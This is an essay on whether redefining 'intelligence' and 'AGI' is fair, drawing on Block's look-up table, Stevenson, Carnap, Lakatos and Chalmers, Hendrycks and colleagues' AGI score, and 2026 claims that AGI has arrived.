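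A person can stop using a test of intelligence without changing their definition of intelligence. When only people played chess well, chess was good evidence of intelligence, because good players could also learn languages, run businesses and do much else. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play well without any of these other abilities. People who then stopped using chess as a test had learned that it was possible to play well without them. It is fair to accuse people of moving the goalposts only if they had said that playing chess well was enough for intelligence. It is also unfair to hold today's sceptics to what other people said fifty years ago.

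In a LessWrong thread about whether intelligence is compatible with any goal, a commenter blamed the fear of AI on theorists "latching onto the first plausible definition" of intelligence, which was optimisation towards a goal fixed from the start. The commenter argued that this definition describes frightening imaginary machines but nothing that people normally call intelligent, and gave the example of the ancient Egyptians, who couldn't have said what result humanity was working towards. The other person replied, reasonably, that they had never offered this as a definition of intelligence.

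Legg and Hutter are more open to this criticism, because their measure gives AIXI the top score by construction. In their defence, the measure resembles the informal definitions they had collected from other people.

The best-known example of the charge about "simple" is eli_sennesh's from 2014. Legg and Hutter did change the meaning when they suggested that practical tests should count running time as well as program length, but they announced the change and explained it, so it misled nobody.

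### Block's defence

In 1981, Block had an imaginary opponent make the same charge. The opponent says that we normally judge intelligence by what a system does, so Block has merely proposed "a new meaning for the word" by adding a condition about how the system works internally.

Block's first answer is Jones, who copies moves between two chess grandmasters. People who find out how Jones plays stop thinking he is a genius, and they don't feel that they have changed the meaning of "genius". Our ordinary concept therefore already allows impressive performance to mislead us. (One of Block's colleagues told him that the story is true.)

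A behaviourist has a good reply to this. Jones can't play a decent game on his own, so we discover that he lacks a capacity we thought he had. Block's table does have the capacity for conversation, as Block himself insists. The example shows that we care how a particular performance is produced, but not that we would care how a complete capacity is produced.

Block's other answer comes from Putnam's account of natural kind terms, such as "gold" and "water". According to Putnam, we use such a word for whatever has the same underlying nature as our usual samples, even before we know what that nature is. Many prospectors mistook iron pyrites for gold because it is yellow and shiny, and the chemists who corrected them weren't changing the meaning of "gold". If "intelligence" works like this, Block can reject a system that meets all the usual criteria without changing the meaning of the word.

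The opponent then asks whether it isn't chauvinist to require a machine to be like us. Perhaps the machine has "shmintelligence", which we lack, and who is to say that our intelligence is better? Block replies that he rejects the machine because its processing lacks the richness that intelligence needs, not just because it is different.

### Is intelligence a natural kind?

All gold atoms have 79 protons, which explains why gold is heavy, yellow and slow to corrode. For intelligence to be a natural kind in this sense, intelligent beings would need a shared inner nature that explains what they can do. But Block's imagined Martians have psychological mechanisms very unlike ours, and he is sure they are intelligent. At the end of his paper, he warns against assuming that all intelligent behaviour shares any particular kind of processing, beyond a minimum of richness. That leaves very little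 shared inner nature for the word "intelligence" to refer to on Putnam's account.

Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) treats concepts more loosely, as "bundles of useful correlations". We call someone strong because people who can lift heavy weights also tend to have a firm grip and wrestle well. If these abilities were unrelated, the word would be useless. In people, intellectual abilities are correlated about as strongly. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands at 0.76.

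A correlation of 0.72 means that one score accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52), so there can be many exceptions. Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which is high, but some professors score at least as high. So we can say that Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but perhaps not whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

This seems closer to how people use the word, and it explains why they disagree about machines. In humans, the abilities are correlated because of things like health, schooling and the brain, none of which a machine needs to share. A person who can talk sensibly for an hour can almost certainly also learn a card game, but Block's table can talk sensibly without being able to learn the game. If "intelligent" stands for a bundle of abilities that normally go together, it is unclear whether the word applies to a system that has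 only some of them. We then have to decide how to extend the word, and some ways of extending it are better than others.

### Poets, fish, polyhedra and a squirrel

Charles Stevenson's 1938 account of persuasive definitions can help us decide whether a new definition is fair. A persuasive definition gives a word a new meaning while keeping the feelings attached to it. For example, some nineteenth-century critics said that Alexander Pope was not a poet. They were using "poet" in a narrower sense than usual, and readers who accepted this sense thought less of Pope without learning anything new about his verse. Stevenson noticed that such definitions often come with the words "real" or "true", so talk of "true intelligence" deserves some suspicion. Bender (2026) argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start. For their grant proposal, McCarthy and his colleagues needed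 a label that would tie together diverse problems, appeal to funders and set their work apart from cybernetics.

Rudolf Carnap was more optimistic about new definitions. In 1950 he described explication, the replacement of a vague everyday concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example is "fish". People once used the word for any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists narrowed it to cold-blooded animals with gills because these share many other features, which allows far more general statements about them.

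Fruitfulness matters most in deciding whether a change of definition is fair. Block considers the reply that his opponents' definition might be a reconstruction of the everyday concept, to be judged by how much it helps psychology. He answers that nobody had given "the slightest reason" to expect any help from it, and that the record of behaviourist psychology suggested that it would not help. Legg and Hutter's measure is more fruitful, since it has led to theorems, but it departs from the everyday concept by allowing look-up tables to count as intelligent.

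Imre Lakatos examined what mathematicians do with counterexamples in *Proofs and Refutations*, which he wrote as a classroom conversation. The class discusses Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One pupil responds that this monster isn't a real polyhedron and changes the definition to exclude it. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. It saves the formula, but nobody learns anything, and the next counterexample will require another change.

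A better response is to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. The proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat. This can't be done with the hollow cube, because its surface is in two separate pieces. The formula therefore holds for solids whose surface can be stretched flat after losing a face. This condition also excludes the hollow cube, but it comes from the proof and explains why the formula fails there.

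In 2011, David Chalmers published a method for finding out whether a dispute is merely about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the original dispute. An earlier story by William James shows how this works. A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man walks round the tree, and the squirrel keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. If nobody may say "go round", everyone agrees that he passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel and is never behind its back, so they have nothing left to argue about.

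### AIXI without the word

Eli_sennesh made Chalmers's move in 2014 by proposing to drop the word "intelligence". Applied to the sentence "AIXI is intelligent", it leaves several questions that don't depend on the word:

| Question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Does AIXI earn more reward than any other agent, averaged over all computable environments? | Yes, if the average uses AIXI's own weights |
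| Can a real machine do nearly as well across a similar range? | Unknown. AIXItl is far too slow, and the version that runs on real computers gives up most of the range |
| How much do people have to supply through the universal computer, the rewards and the first observations? | Unknown, but a bad choice of computer can make AIXI useless |
| Does AIXI go through anything like steps of reasoning? | Some of the programs it considers would. Whether those steps are AIXI's own is disputed |
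| Will people build capable machines by approximating AIXI? | So far, the most capable ones have come from training large networks |

The two main opponents in 2014 could have agreed on the answer to the first question. XiXiDu's doubts about practical AI concerned the second question, and the critic's joke about the human operator concerned the third. No definition of intelligence would settle these serious disagreements.

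Block would say that the list leaves out whether AIXI thinks. If we forbid the word "think" as well, Block would have to describe the kind of processing he means. Chalmers allows that some concepts may be too basic to explain in other words, and a dispute about one of them would be real even though it couldn't be restated without the disputed word. Thought doesn't seem to be such a concept for Block, because he hopes to explain it in terms of processing.

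### Three tests and the efficiency condition

The first three tools suggest tests for a change of definition. Lakatos's example suggests that the change should have a reason that would hold even if nobody had thought of the disputed case. To guard against persuasive definitions and chauvinism, the new condition should apply equally to humans. If we would still call a person who failed it intelligent, it doesn't belong in the definition. Finally, following Carnap, the change should help us explain or predict something.

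The requirement that intelligence be efficient is a good test case because people have used it against both natural selection and look-up tables. Yudkowsky added it partly with natural selection in mind, which sounds like monster-barring, but there is also an independent reason for it. We infer from people's good answers that they think, and the inference is sound because nobody's head could store all those answers in advance. It fails for Block's table, which does store them. A limit on storage therefore states an assumption that the inference needs, much like the condition that a surface can be stretched flat.

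Whether humans pass depends on what "efficient" means. They easily stay within a limit on storage but, as Block pointed out, might violate a ban on exponential methods. If efficiency means low energy use, a woman who needed twice as many meals as her sister to do the same thinking would be less intelligent, which nobody believes.

The storage limit is also the most useful for prediction. If a system gives far more right answers than it could store, we can expect it to answer questions that nobody listed. We can predict little about its answers from its energy use.

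Even the storage limit has a problem. A mathematician with an enormous memory could learn all 10²⁰ products of ten-digit numbers by heart and also be able to do long multiplication. Her store would be at least as large as the list of products, but she would plainly know how to multiply. If the limit were part of the definition, we would have to fail her under the equal-application test. The limit works much better as a rule of evidence. We can rule out that a system is just retrieving its answers if its store is small, but we can't tell either way from a large store alone.

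### A score for general intelligence

The charge of shifting definitions is now most common in arguments about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, complained that the term acts as "a constantly moving goalpost" and tried to fix it in place. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests go together. It gives them ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

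| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

These figures describe models from 2023 and 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues call such profiles "jagged". They warn that developers can use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, a developer can hide a model's inability to form lasting memories by giving it a very long text to read at the start of each session.

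The definition does well on independence, since psychologists drew up the list of abilities to study people, long before anyone argued about chatbots. It is also separate from the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, and let evaluators use the best tests available at the time. Evaluators can therefore replace a test that developers have trained for without changing the definition. The profile is also useful for prediction. For example, a model that scores zero on memory storage will have to relearn its user's preferences in every session.

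The requirement of equal application is harder to meet. A deaf professor would get few or no points for hearing, and so could hardly score much above 90%, but nobody doubts her general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person rather than anyone with a degree. The total is therefore a reasonable target for engineers, but not a minimum for general intelligence.

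They also admit that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% while having no long-term memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) responds by changing how the ten scores are combined. It treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency" across all the abilities and varies an exponent that determines how much a weak ability lowers the result. One example is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. If a system has nine perfect scores and 10% of the points for the tenth ability, its ordinary average is 91% and its geometric mean is 79%. If it scores zero on the tenth, its ordinary average is 90% and its geometric mean is zero. Whether such a system counts as nearly an AGI or nothing like one therefore depends on which average is used, and the theory of human abilities doesn't specify one.

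*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates competing definitions of AGI against a list of criteria. It rates this definition highly for being based on established tests and for naming the people it compares machines with, but faults it for not specifying whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when prompted. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that most of the AI debate about general intelligence has ignored the research on human intelligence tests, where the term already had a definition.

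### Claims that AGI is already here

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports their case and other philosophers' replies. Chen and his co-authors say that general intelligence has no exact threshold, but that humans clearly have it and pocket calculators clearly don't. They argue that we credit other people with it because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way.

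Tim Maudlin answered with the look-up table, which would pass any such test and which, he wrote, no one would call "in the least intelligent". He denied that it is biased to treat people and machines differently. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if she knows that somebody has filled the shop with imitations. In the same way, how a machine came about is relevant evidence. This is a good defence of looking inside the machine. But Maudlin also wrote that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent. The look-up table can't show this, because language models don't work like one.

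Daniel Story thought the authors used the word in a "shifty" way. They begin by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that some of these tasks involve controlling a body, the authors call that requirement an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition refers to humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) points out a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The authors' response is a fairly clear example of changing a definition to suit a conclusion. They could fix the problem by excluding bodily tasks from the definition at the start, but they would then be claiming less.

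Another disagreement in the same exchange is mostly about words. Children learn a language from far less text than a model needs. The authors reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi objects that the difference in data is too large for this comparison, and that it suggests children recognise patterns while models rely on quantity. Both sides accept that models need more data. If they stop using the word "intelligence", the remaining question is whether models and children learn in different ways, which researchers can investigate.

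The claims that followed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September were much vaguer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition, test or threshold.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. By that standard the evidence for Astra was mixed. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating work with many steps. But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no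 longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. This resembles the technique Stevenson described, since the word keeps its excitement after losing its definition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*.

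The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that announcing AGI without first defining it confuses the debate, and that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) describes him as one of the best-known critics of current AI, and such critics are the people usually accused of moving the goalposts. But Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so he had endorsed a standard almost a year before Astra existed.

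Ethan Mollick was more careful than Brockman and Huang when he reviewed a later model in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He first said he would count an AI as AGI if it was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He admitted that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He then tested the model on hard tasks in several fields and concluded that it was "almost" AGI. Readers who disagree can at least say whether they object to his definition or his evidence.
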